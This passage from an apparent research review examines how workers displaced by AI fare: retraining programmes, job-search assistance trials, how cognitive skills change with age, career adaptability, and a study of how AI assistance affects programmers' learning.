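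The papers also define a safer job differently. Jacobs and Canedy measured routine work because they think it better describes the automation that workers faced before 2023. By that measure, a warehouse worker who becomes a paralegal has moved to a safer job, although AI can now do much of a paralegal's work. A customer service agent who becomes a truck driver has moved to a job less exposed to AI, but perhaps one with more routine manual work. Truck driving was the most common job among trainees after they left WIOA, so the different definitions could partly explain why the papers' results differ.

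Missing data is an even bigger problem for Jacobs and Canedy. In a random tenth of their records, they could calculate the occupation-based index for only 22,972 periods of participation, about one in a hundred. They also had to leave out people with no recorded pay after the programme, so actual results are probably worse than their index suggests.

Both papers could be broadly right. The estimates by Hyman and colleagues are more relevant to someone deciding whether to take a course, though they are probably somewhat high. For a government considering whether WIOA could move large numbers of office workers into other occupations, it matters more that the program trains so few of its participants.

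### Where people laid off from exposed jobs are going

Neither paper includes much about people who lost work after AI tools became common in offices. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports early results from an October 2026 note by Pierfrancesco Mei, one of the Goldman Sachs economists who had studied earlier technologies. Mei used a US government survey of people who had lost jobs involuntarily. Those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later.

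The one-year figure is less reliable because it probably rests on a small group. The survey took place in January 2026, when very few people laid off in 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The evidence for a slower return to work is stronger. The extra delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks for younger people.

Many of these people seem to eventually find what Lichtenberg's article calls "an AI-exposed job, too". That would be unsurprising, since the claims clerk's experience is worth most to another insurer, and a similar job spares her the cost of a course. But the next insurer may soon buy the same software. Goldman found that workers displaced by earlier waves of technology remained at high risk of losing work again for years.

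Goldman also found that college students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to faster-growing jobs that are less exposed to AI. A student can choose such a subject at almost no extra cost, while a 45-year-old clerk would have to pay for a second education.

### Exposure scores go out of date

Anyone choosing a course needs to know what AI will be able to do when they finish it and for some years afterwards. Exposure scores describe only what AI could do, or what people thought it could do, when researchers calculated them. The main score that Hyman and colleagues used dates from before ChatGPT and gives each occupation a single value for the whole period from 2012 to 2023.

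They also used a newer score that Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model. A task gets full weight if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half weight if that would require extra software built around the model. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone could speed up three of them, and four more would need extra software. The score is 0.3 plus half of 0.4, or 0.5. Once developers build that software, AI can speed up seven of the ten tasks, but the score stays at 0.5 because four still get half weight. If a better model could speed up those four by itself, the score should rise to 0.7, but the published score won't change until someone rates the occupation again.

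These scores are still influential. The IMF and the European Parliament have cited the 2023 paper, according to Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026). Cohere, which sells language models, points out that researchers based the scores on one model and an American list of occupations, so the errors can compound when officials apply the scores elsewhere.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, uses records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to classify 321 occupations by how much people use AI in them. It estimates that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations with the most AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. If that is right, staying in these occupations can cost workers money even if they keep their jobs. Usage data is more current than expert ratings,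 but it doesn't show which occupations AI will have changed by the time a worker finishes a two-year course.

A score based on language models can also miss the effects of other machines. Truck drivers look safe by that measure because a chatbot can't drive a truck, but their jobs depend much more on progress in self-driving vehicles.

### Licences and other barriers

Many of the jobs that trainees moved into require a licence or certificate. Of the trainees Jacobs and Canedy studied, 16% became heavy-truck drivers, 5% registered nurses, 5% licensed practical nurses and 3% medical assistants. Truck drivers can qualify in weeks, but registered nurses need years of study.

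Even apart from skill, a licence can be worth having because it limits the number of people competing for the work, and the law may still require a qualified person after a machine can do some of the tasks. Hyman and colleagues note that part of the gain from training may come from getting past a licensing barrier rather than from learning AI-related skills. But the barrier is hardest on people who can't afford a long course. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) count 6.1 million Americans, mostly in clerical and administrative work, who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

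Quicker retraining options often lead to poor jobs. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate by the economist David Deming that about 40% of participants go into low-paid support work, such as nursing assistance, with little chance of promotion. Participants can choose from more than 75,000 courses, but they have no comparable figures on how past students did.

Apprenticeships avoid some of these problems. An apprentice earns a wage while learning, and the employer has a reason to change the training when the work changes. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprentices had the highest success rate in WIOA, though employers may pick people who would have done well anyway. Apprenticeships made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24.

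## Do job seekers search well, and does help improve their search?

Few WIOA participants get training, so most people who lose a job have to find another using the skills they already have. Many misjudge their chances, especially after a long time out of work, and some consider too few kinds of job. A single meeting with a counsellor can get people back to work sooner and costs very little, but part of the benefit may come from their taking jobs that other job seekers would have got.

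### The decisions in a job search

Job seekers have to decide how much time to spend searching, how wide a range of jobs to consider, and the lowest pay to accept, which economists call the reservation wage. All three decisions depend on what they think their chances are. A bookkeeper who expects an offer from another accounts department next month has good reason to turn down a job in a call centre, but will lose pay by doing so if no accounts department is hiring.

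Suppose she could start today in a job paying $42,500 a year, or hold out for one like her old job at $50,000. Each month of waiting costs her about $3,540 in pay. With a 20% chance of an offer each month, she will wait five months on average and lose $17,700, which the higher salary will make up in about two years and four months. With a 5% chance, she will wait 20 months on average and lose $70,800, which will take nearly nine and a half years to make up. Unemployment benefits would reduce both losses, but the longer wait would still cost four times as much.

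This mistake is easy to make in a shrinking occupation, because a worker's past experience is out of date. If the bookkeeper found her last job within weeks, she will probably expect to do so again, and may learn otherwise only from her own rejections. Suppose she starts by thinking the 20% and 5% figures are equally likely. The chance of going six months without an offer is 26% if the 20% figure is right and 74% if the 5% figure is. After six months without an offer, she should therefore think the 5% figure is nearly three times as likely, and start looking at other work.

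### Optimism among the long-term unemployed

Many job seekers don't revise their expectations like this. In *Job Seekers’ Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020) compared what unemployed Americans expected with what happened to them. Their main source was a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which covered 948 job seekers between 2012 and 2019. Respondents estimated how likely they were to have a job within three months, and later interviews showed whether they did. In a second survey, 2,384 people claiming unemployment benefits in New Jersey answered similar questions in 2009 and 2010.

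Job seekers' estimates of their chances helped predict who found work. Among people whose estimates were in the lowest tenth, 18% found a job within three months, compared with 72% of those in the highest tenth. But on average people overestimated their chances by 8 percentage points, or about 20%. Most of this error came from the long-term unemployed. People who had recently lost a job judged their chances about right, but as time out of work increased, expectations fell only half as much as the actual chance of finding a job.

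That comparison involves different people at different stages, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Mueller and colleagues therefore followed the same people across interviews. These people's stated chances of finding a job hardly changed over time in the New York Fed survey, but rose by about 2 percentage points a month in New Jersey.

A long spell of unemployment does not necessarily ruin a person's job prospects. Mueller and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the fall in job-finding rates over a spell of unemployment reflects differences between job seekers that existed from the start, though the margin of error is wide. People with good prospects found work quickly, and many of those still unemployed had always had poor prospects without realising it. In some experiments, employers replied less often to applicants who had been out of work for longer, which suggests that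 long unemployment itself hurts their chances, but the results of such experiments are mixed.

Someone who doesn't know their chances are poor has no reason to accept lower pay, so optimism can prolong unemployment. In Mueller and colleagues' model, correcting people's beliefs would reduce the share who stay unemployed for more than six months by 2 to 3 percentage points. The errors account for 11 to 12% of long-term unemployment, measured relative to short-term unemployment. They are worth correcting, but most long-term unemployment has other causes. The surveys also did not single out people from shrinking occupations, whose errors could well be larger.

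### Suggesting other occupations

People willing to do other work may not know what else they could do. Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, built a website to help with this and tested it on 300 job seekers in Edinburgh. Participants came to a computer room once a week for 12 weeks and searched for real vacancies. For the first three weeks, everyone used an ordinary search page. A randomly chosen half could then switch to a new one.

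Job seekers entered the occupation they wanted on the new page. It then listed occupations that people in that line of work often move into, and others that need similar skills, but job seekers didn't have to follow these suggestions. One more click brought up every local vacancy in those occupations. Maps showed where there were fewer unemployed people per vacancy.

People with access to the new page looked at a wider range of jobs and got 44% more interviews. Most of the gain came from those who had been searching in only a few occupations. Their interviews roughly doubled, and most of that increase came from people who had been out of work for more than 80 days. Those who had already been searching widely narrowed their search and showed no sign of getting more interviews. The result for narrow searchers held up better than the overall figure when Belot and colleagues changed their statistical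 methods.

They suggest that people who have just lost a job still see their old occupation as by far their best option, so they aren't drawn to others. After a few months of failing to find work, they find the alternatives more appealing. This fits with the surveys, because a person can lose confidence in one occupation and still be too confident of finding a job of some kind.

There was no sign that the extra interviews led to more jobs. Few participants found work during the trial, so it was too small to show whether they did. Employers may also interview career changers but then hire someone with experience. A larger trial would be worth the money, since the website cost only £20,000 to design and adding it to an existing job site would cost almost nothing per user.

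Because the method relies on people's past job moves and on similarity of skills, it would probably suggest other office jobs to an insurance claims clerk displaced by AI, and many of those jobs are just as exposed. Its suggestions would have to account for expected changes in demand as well as past demand.

General information seems to help less. *Learning about job search* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2018) tested a brochure that explained search strategies and the consequences of unemployment, and encouraged people to look actively for work. The trial covered 53,753 recently unemployed people in Germany, according to J-PAL's *Providing Job Search Information to Improve Job Seekers' Employment and Earnings*. A 2015 version of the paper reports that the effects on the whole sample were positive but mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Among people at higher risk of long-term unemployment,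 employment and earnings rose by about 4% over the following year. That is a good return on a brochure if an employment agency can identify these people early.

### Confidence and setbacks

Looking for work involves a lot of rejection, and some people give up. A Michigan programme called JOBS II tried to prevent this with five four-hour morning workshops over one week, in groups of about 16. Two trainers taught people how to search and prepared them for setbacks, aiming to increase their confidence and motivation.

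*Two Years After a Job Loss* (Vinokur, Schul and colleagues, 2000) reports on a randomised trial with 1,801 people, most of whom had lost their jobs weeks earlier. The trial excluded people who expected their old employer to take them back and those with severe symptoms of depression. Researchers invited 1,249 of the participants to the workshop and gave the rest a booklet of job-search advice.

Two years later, the invited group was more likely to be working at least 20 hours a week. They also worked longer hours, had worked full-time for more of the past year, had higher monthly incomes, and had fewer symptoms of depression. Their hourly pay was no higher. These results include everyone who was invited, even the 46% who never attended, so the effect on those who attended was probably larger.

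People who started with little motivation to search gained the most in hours and months of work. Those who had felt least in control of their lives and least confident about job hunting gained the most in mental health. Vinokur and colleagues also found that people who were often criticised or insulted by a partner or someone else close to them did worse on most measures of work, whether or not they had an invitation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the people around a job seeker may affect how the search goes.

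Similar programmes have had good results elsewhere. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined evaluations of 47 programmes and found that participants' odds of getting a job were 2.67 times those of the comparison groups. If 40% of a comparison group found work, for example, about 64% of participants would. Programmes were effective only if they worked on both skills and motivation, and they helped the short-term unemployed more than the long-term unemployed.

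Ordinary public services are unlikely to have an effect that large, since much larger trials have found far smaller effects. Some of the 47 evaluations did not assign participants at random, and researchers may be more likely to publish small studies when the results are good. The finding that help needs to address both skills and motivation is more useful than the average effect.

### Required meetings for people on unemployment benefits

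Voluntary workshops reach only the people who choose to attend, but many US states require some benefit claimants to meet a member of staff. In Nevada, staff first checked that the person was eligible and looking for work. In the same meeting, they assessed the person's skills, drew up a search plan, helped with a résumé and referred them to employers with suitable vacancies. Anyone who missed the meeting without a good reason lost their benefits.

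*Evidence Summary for Nevada’s Reemployment and Eligibility Assessment Program* (Arnold Ventures, 2023) describes two large randomised trials that Nevada ran, along with results from other states. Arnold Ventures helped to fund the second Nevada trial. *Rhode Island Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment (RESEA) Program Evaluation* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2025) reports on a newer trial of the programme's successor, which required two meetings, usually online.

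| Trial | Claimants | Average gain in earnings | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2009 | 32,751 | 18% | First 18 months |
| Nevada, 2014–15 | 91,151 | 13% | First five years |
| Indiana, New York, Washington and Wisconsin, from 2015 | Nearly 300,000 | 2% | First year |
| Rhode Island, 2022–23 | 23,549 | 3.5% | About 15 months |

Nevada's results are remarkable for a programme that cost about $290 per person, but no other state in the table has matched them. One likely reason is that Nevada's staff helped people themselves, immediately. Staff in other states often referred people to another office, and many of those people never got help. Rhode Island's result is probably a better guide to what a competent state can expect today. Claimants there spent two fewer weeks on benefits, and the programme cost $3 million and saved the state about $7.9 million.

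It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the advice rather than the pressure. In Rhode Island, the same services were open to everyone, so the trial measured the effect of making people attend. The threat of losing benefits may have made some of them search harder before they met anyone. Very few people in the first Nevada trial lost their benefits over the meeting, so disqualification itself explains little of the gain.

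An older experiment tested the effect of pressure to search by letting some claimants collect benefits without proving that they were looking for work. *Effects of the unemployment insurance work test on long-term employment outcomes* follows the participants for nine years. The requirement made little difference to claimants as a whole. But when people who had permanently lost their jobs had to search, they returned to work sooner, earned more and stayed longer with their next employer. These people are the most like workers displaced by AI, and pressure to search does not seem to have led them to take worse jobs.

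*Long-Term and Heterogeneous Effects of Job-Search Assistance* (Manoli, Michaelides and Patel, 2018) used tax records to follow people from the first Nevada trial for eight years. In 2010, the programme raised the share with a job by 4.2 percentage points, from about 70%. The effect shrank to 2.8 points by 2014 and was too small to distinguish from chance after that. Over the eight years, people in the programme earned $18,879 more in total. They were also more likely to remain homeowners.

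But Manoli and colleagues estimate that the programme reduced long-term employment for about 40% of the people it was meant to help, mostly those who would have had good chances of working anyway. They think counsellors may have changed people's ideas about how to search. Advice to look more widely helps somebody from a declining industry who doesn't know what else is available. But somebody whose skills are in demand may do better to keep looking in their own field, and could end up in a poor job that doesn't last if they follow that advice.

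This estimate is much less certain than the average effect because it relies on a statistical model's predictions for each person. The long-term results also needed more adjustment than a randomised trial normally does. The two groups differed somewhat in age and other respects, so Manoli and colleagues reweighted the data and excluded the 48% of the control group and 26% of the programme group who had no close match in the other group. Still, a counsellor who tells every claimant to search more widely is bound to be wrong about some of them. With AI, the difficulty is telling occupations in decline from those only going through a bad year.

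### Whose job did they get?

All of these trials compare people who got help with people who didn't, and both groups may be competing for the same jobs. If a counsellor helps one applicant get a job that someone in the other group would have had, the difference between the groups grows even though no more people are working.

Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do labor market policies have displacement effects?*, designed a trial to measure this crowding out, using job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets in France. They first randomly assigned each market a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose who in that market would get the offer.

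Suppose a town has 100 job seekers, and 40 of them would find a stable job without any programme. The programme helps half of them, chosen by lottery. Of the 50 who get help, 23 find stable jobs (46%), compared with 18 of the other 50 (36%). An ordinary trial would report a gain of 10 percentage points, but the town has only one more person in a stable job than it would have had without the programme. Researchers can detect this problem by also studying towns where nobody gets help. In those towns, 40% of job seekers find stable jobs, compared with 36% of the people who missed out in the first town.

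The French results followed this pattern. After eight months, people assigned to the programme were more likely to have found a stable job, but the gain didn't last. Some of them also took jobs that eligible people who got no help would otherwise have found, especially where jobs were scarce and where job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. Crepon and colleagues conclude that the programme had very little net benefit.

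Crowding out is a serious problem for the Nevada results, since neither trial measured it and the first took place when unemployment was above 12%. The second trial found large gains in a much stronger economy, which is reassuring but doesn't rule it out. Other European studies disagree about how common crowding out is.

Crowding out matters much more to a government than to a person deciding whether to accept help. About 15% of claimants in the first Nevada trial were in the programme. Suppose every extra job participants got would otherwise have gone to someone in the control group. The 4.2-point difference would then consist of a gain of about 3.6 points for each participant and a loss of 0.6 points for each person in the control group. The programme would have created no jobs, but anyone offered a place should still have taken it.

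A website that steers job seekers towards occupations where employers can't fill their vacancies should cause less crowding out than some other kinds of help. Those job seekers take fewer jobs from other people, and firms that can fill posts faster may create more of them. Coaching a hundred translators to compete for the same five jobs has neither benefit.

### When AI writes the application

Most of these trials took place before job seekers could ask a chatbot to write an application. The Nevada meeting included help with a résumé, and anyone with a phone can now get similar help from AI. Good workers who write badly probably have the most to gain, since a clumsy letter can hide strong qualifications.

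The advantage of applying with AI shrinks when everyone uses it. Suppose 100 people want ten vacancies and each has time to apply for five, so each employer gets 50 applications on average. If AI lets everyone apply for all ten, each employer gets 100, but there are still only ten jobs. A tailored letter also used to be evidence that an applicant could write and had made an effort. Now that AI can produce one in ten seconds, employers have a reason to rely more on things that are harder to produce, such as past job titles, references and test results.

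That would be worst for people changing occupation. A claims clerk applying to run a hospital's admissions desk has the wrong job titles, and the cover letter was her chance to explain why her experience is relevant. AI interviewers could give her another chance, because they let an employer interview every applicant cheaply. But if the software scores her answers by comparing them with those of people already in the job, she may do no better than she did on paper. An interview would also be worth less to her than it was to the job seekers in Edinburgh, because so many other applicants would get one.

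### How much of the loss a better search can recover

For a worker who earned $50,000 and can now expect $42,500, a gain of 3.5%, as in Rhode Island, would recover about $1,500 a year, or a fifth of the lost pay. A gain of 13%, as in Nevada's second trial, would recover about $5,500, or nearly three-quarters.

Even the first figure may be too optimistic for someone already back at work. The trials' earnings averages include people who earned nothing, so getting people into work sooner or for more of the year raises the average even if nobody's rate of pay improves. The Michigan workshop raised monthly incomes without raising hourly pay. Staff help in the WIA trial also raised average earnings without clearly closing displaced workers' pay gap.

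Job search help is still worth offering first, because it costs a few hundred dollars, while a training course can cost a year's pay. It works best for people who are looking in the wrong place or have stopped looking. But if AI leaves a city with 50 openings for 200 bookkeepers, searching better only changes which 50 people get them. The other 150 need a different occupation, and if their skills are of little use to employers in that occupation, they will start on lower pay however well they search.

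## Can adults learn new skills quickly, and can flexibility be trained?

Workers who change occupation often have to retrain in middle age. People get slower at solving unfamiliar problems from early adulthood, but their reading and maths keep improving into their forties, so a lack of mental capacity probably doesn't stop most of them from retraining. Lack of time, money or basic skills stops more people, as does a shortage of employers willing to take on beginners. Exercises meant to make people more flexible mostly improve their performance on those exercises rather than their flexibility in general.

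### Three abilities

Advice to "stay flexible" combines several abilities that psychologists measure separately. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason quickly about unfamiliar problems. In a typical test, people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes the pattern. Crystallised intelligence is accumulated knowledge, often measured with a vocabulary test. Cognitive flexibility is the ability to switch between tasks, rules or ways of thinking when circumstances change.

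Psychologists often measure flexibility with a task-switching test. Numbers appear on a screen one at a time. If the number is blue, the person presses a key to say whether it is odd or even, and if it is red, whether it is above or below five. People respond more slowly just after the colour changes because they have to switch rules. Someone who takes 0.7 seconds when the rule stays the same and 0.9 seconds when it changes has a switch cost of 0.2 seconds. People with lower switch costs are more flexible, at least in this narrow sense.

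An insurance claims clerk who moves to a hospital admissions desk would use all three abilities. She would have to work out an unfamiliar computer system and stop applying the insurer's rules, while her experience with forms and upset customers would still be useful. But the switch cost is a delay of a fifth of a second in a screen task, and a low one doesn't show that someone could spend a year learning a new job.

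### How these abilities change with age

For *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?*, Hartshorne and Germine (2015) tested 48,537 people online and reanalysed older results from standard IQ and memory tests. They found no single age at which people are at their best. According to MIT, where Hartshorne worked, people processed information fastest at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25 and began to drop at about 35. People were best at judging others' emotions in their forties or fifties, and their vocabulary peaked in their late sixties or early seventies.

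Flexibility is one of the executive functions, the abilities people use to control their attention and actions. These seem to peak early. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* puts their peak at age 22, compared with 34 for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories*, which pooled follow-up data on 14,389 adults, found that executive function, attention and language began to decline in the early thirties, while memory began to decline only after 50. Individuals varied widely around these averages.

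The decline after an early peak can be shallow for decades, so a 45-year-old isn't necessarily a poor learner. In the study that puts the peak at 22, the steep fall comes after about 75.

### Why comparing age groups can mislead

Many studies of ageing test people of different ages at about the same time, so differences between generations can look like effects of ageing. Suppose that in 2012 the average 30-year-old scores 270 on a reading test and the average 60-year-old scores 250. The 60-year-olds went to school in the 1950s and 1960s, when more people left school early, and they might have scored only 240 at the age of 30. In that case they have gained 10 points since then, although the comparison with today's 30-year-olds suggests a loss of 20.

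Vocabulary scores may show this happening. In the older IQ data, vocabulary peaked when people were in their late forties, about 20 years younger than in the online tests. Hartshorne and Germine think better education and more jobs involving reading may explain the later peak.

Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025), in *Age and cognitive skills*, avoided much of this problem by comparing the same people's reading and maths scores over time. They used data from 3,263 Germans aged 16 to 65 who took tests in 2011–12 and again about three and a half years later. They also corrected for luck, because someone who does unusually badly on one test has often had a bad day and will tend to score higher next time without having learned anything.

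When Hanushek and colleagues compared Germans of different ages at a single point in time, average literacy fell steadily from the age of 20. When they followed the same people over time, literacy rose until 46 and then declined only slightly. Numeracy peaked at 41 and then declined more than literacy, but at 65 it was still no lower than in the early twenties.

Hanushek and colleagues joined the short-term score changes of people at different ages, because nobody took the tests at both 20 and 65. This works only if the scores of today's 25-year-olds will change with age at about the same rate as those of today's 55-year-olds did.

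They also asked workers how often they did things like reading memos or calculating budgets, at work and at home. Those who used their skills more than the median worker showed no decline on average up to age 65. Among those who used them less, skills began to decline in the mid-thirties. White-collar workers over 40 kept improving if they used their skills often, and stayed about level if they didn't. Using skills at work was about twice as strongly related to improvement as using them at home.

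Hanushek and colleagues don't claim that using a skill preserves it. People whose skills are growing may move into more demanding jobs, and people in poor health may read less. The difference remained among people with similar health and exercise habits, which makes it more plausible that using skills helps preserve them. If it does, moving to a less skilled job harms workers in a way that their pay doesn't reflect. A bookkeeper who spends three years stacking shelves would lose practice at the reading and arithmetic she needs for a course.

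### Coping when a problem changes

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a survey that comes closer to the everyday meaning of flexibility. Its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested "adaptive problem solving", which OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* defines as the capacity to reach a goal in a changing situation when no method is immediately available. OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average results for 16-to-65-year-olds:

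| Level | What people can do | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | Solve simple problems with little irrelevant information | 29% |
| 2 | Adjust to changes that are obvious and come one at a time | 38% |
| 3 | Keep up with frequent changes and tell which ones matter | 27% |
| 4 | Rethink the whole problem after an unexpected change | 5% |

On this test, about two-thirds of adults therefore cope only with changes that are simple and easy to see. That is worrying if AI changes jobs in ways that are complicated and hard to see. But the test takes minutes, and people who do badly on it may still master a new job over several months with a colleague's help.

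In nearly every country, adults aged 55 to 65 scored lowest. The OECD points out that results from a single date can't separate the effects of age from those of growing up at a different time. The average score was 276 in Finland and Japan but 218 in Chile, a gap bigger than the standard deviation among adults across the OECD. Upbringing, schooling and work probably explain much of this gap, so the ability is unlikely to be fixed at birth. However, this doesn't show that a course could raise an adult's score.

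People with higher problem-solving scores earn more and are more likely to be in the labour force, even after the OECD adjusts for other characteristics. The survey does not track people through a layoff, so it can't show whether good problem solvers recover faster.

### Who trains, and what stops the rest

About 40% of adults in OECD countries take part in education or training each year, according to the OECD's *Trends in Adult Learning*. The rate ranges from 58% in Finland and Norway to 13% in Korea. Little of this training could prepare anyone for a new occupation. Of job-related courses outside formal education, 42% last a day or less and another 40% last up to a week. Health and safety is the most common subject. Only 8% of adults are enrolled in formal education.

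Half of adults neither trained nor wanted to. Another quarter wanted training, or more of it, but could not take it. OECD's *Why is participation not more common?* lists their main reasons as lack of time because of work or family (48%), a lack of suitable courses (14%) and cost (13%).

These answers can't explain why half had no interest. The OECD thinks that some of them had bad experiences of education, or have seen no course nearby that leads to a better job. Age also matters. In 2023, a third of 60-to-65-year-olds took part in learning, compared with more than half of 25-to-44-year-olds, according to OECD figures reported by Euronews (2025). Skill makes at least as much difference. Low-skilled adults are over 30 percentage points less likely to train than other adults, according to the OECD's *Adult learning*.

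Losing a job gives workers more time to train, and unemployed people do take longer courses. According to the OECD, 38% of unemployed adults train for more than a week, compared with 15% of employed adults. But displaced workers also lose their usual source of training, because most adult learning happens at work, during working hours. Financial support from employers is one of the best predictors of whether people take part. Among workers whose workplace had recently changed its computer technology, 66% had employer-funded training. Workers who keep their jobs when their employer brings in AI have a good chance of getting a course in it, while those who are laid off have to find and pay for one themselves while still covering the rent.

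### Can practice make people more flexible?

A few weeks of flexibility exercises could prepare a worker for any new job only if they produced far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the ones people practised. Researchers have looked for far transfer mostly in older people, hoping to delay mental decline.

The best-known trial is ACTIVE, which began in the United States in 1998 with 2,802 people aged 65 to 94 (Willis and Rebok, 2019, *Overview of the ACTIVE Study at 20 Years*). Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to no training. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors*, a later study of the same people, reports that each training group had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words and stories, the reasoning group worked out patterns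 in series, and the speed group practised spotting things on a screen in less and less time. Some people had booster sessions one and three years later.

People improved a lot right away at the skill they practiced, and *Alzheimer's disease prevention*, a review, reports that the reasoning and speed groups were still better at theirs ten years later. These gains came from only about 11 hours of practice and are good evidence that people over 65 can learn.

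There was much less evidence of wider benefits. *Educating the Brain to Avoid Dementia*, a critical review from 2005, uses ACTIVE to illustrate the limits of such programmes, whose gains are often modest and do not extend beyond the skill that people practise. It also notes that participants often feel their memory has improved at least as much as tests show. *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (Gross, Rebok and Boot, 2019) also says that this kind of training usually fails to improve other mental abilities or everyday life, even though Rebok helps to run ACTIVE.

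Two results from ACTIVE may be exceptions. After ten years, people who had trained showed less decline in their ability to manage daily tasks. Dementia was also 29% less common in the speed group, according to *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population*. The dementia result was only just statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from a 50% reduction to almost none. Even if the reduction is real, a lower risk of dementia at 80 doesn't show that training would help someone learn a new trade at 45.

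The usual explanation for weak transfer is that practice carries over only to the extent that two tasks share the same material or steps. Someone who practises switching between one rule for red numbers and another for blue numbers gets faster because they memorise the two rules and learn to look at the colour first. Neither helps a claims clerk switch between insurance codes and hospital codes. She needs to know both sets of codes well, and she learns them by working with them.

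ACTIVE did not train task switching, and nearly all its participants were past working age, so it is indirect evidence about workers. Younger people might gain more. But a displaced worker with a hundred spare hours would be gambling by spending them on mental exercises instead of learning bookkeeping software or working towards a nursing qualification.

Varied work may improve flexibility more than exercises. Hanushek and colleagues cite research showing that, among people in simple jobs, those who had repeatedly taken on new tasks processed information faster and had better working memory up to 17 years later. But employers may have given the new tasks to their quickest workers, so this is another correlation where either factor could have caused the other.

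### Career adaptability

Vocational psychologists study a broader kind of flexibility called career adaptability. Mark Savickas, who developed the theory, defined career adaptability as a readiness to cope with the predictable tasks of working life and with unpredictable changes. *Italian Adaption of Self-Perceived Employability Scale* lists its four parts as concern for one's future, a feeling of control over it, curiosity about different kinds of work, and confidence in solving problems.

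People rate themselves on these qualities in a questionnaire. *Examining the relationship between self-efficacy, career development, and subjective wellbeing* used a version with 12 statements, including one about taking responsibility for one's actions. Chinese students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so total scores could range from 12 to 60.

According to *Career Adaptability Research*, a later review, the meta-analysis *Career adaptability* (Rudolph, Lavigne and Zacher, 2017) found that people with higher adaptability scores did more career planning, explored more options and were happier with their careers and lives. They also had higher incomes and performed better at work. A second meta-analysis, *Linking dimensions of career adaptability to adaptation results* (2017), covered 76 studies and examined the four parts of adaptability separately.

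The correlations can't show that a more adaptable attitude protects people who lose their jobs, partly because good fortune could be producing the attitude. A programmer with a rising salary has good reason to agree that she controls her future, but she might answer differently a month after a layoff.

Other advantages could explain both the attitude and the outcomes. *Social Support and Career Adaptability* (2025), which combined 73 studies covering 48,624 participants, found that adaptable people have more support from family, friends and colleagues. The same people may tell them about vacancies or lend them money. *Cross-sectional study of the relationship between trait emotional intelligence and career adaptability* cites research linking adaptability to education and to professional work, both of which make it easier to find another job whatever a person's attitude.

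Some of the correlations are also between questionnaires that partly measure the same thing. *Career Adaptability and Career Decision Self-Efficacy* combined 18 studies and found correlations of 0.36 or more between parts of adaptability and people's confidence in making career decisions, but confidence is itself one of the four parts of adaptability.

A better test would measure workers' adaptability before a mass layoff and see whether it predicted later earnings among those with similar jobs, education and savings. A trial that tried to raise adaptability in randomly chosen workers would be better still. The JOBS II workshops came close, but they taught job-search skills as well as building confidence, so we can't tell from them what confidence alone achieved.

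### AI and learning at work

Workers who have to retrain in 2026 can learn from AI models, which earlier displaced workers didn't have. A model can explain double-entry bookkeeping at any hour, at the right level, and as many times as someone asks. But a worker who has the model do the bookkeeping may learn nothing.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when programmers learn something new on the job. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. They gave 52 people, most of them freelance or professional developers, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

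The group that used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged about 65%. The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how. The AI group was barely faster on average, because some people in it spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

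Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the AI:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find errors and check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
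| Asked for code along with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had it do everything, and learned about as much as people with no AI. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with. Random assignment supports only the overall comparison between people with and without AI, and even that comes from a quiz taken right after the task. The assistant was also a chat window running GPT-4o, an older model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that write code without needing careful questions, such as the AI agents many developers now use.

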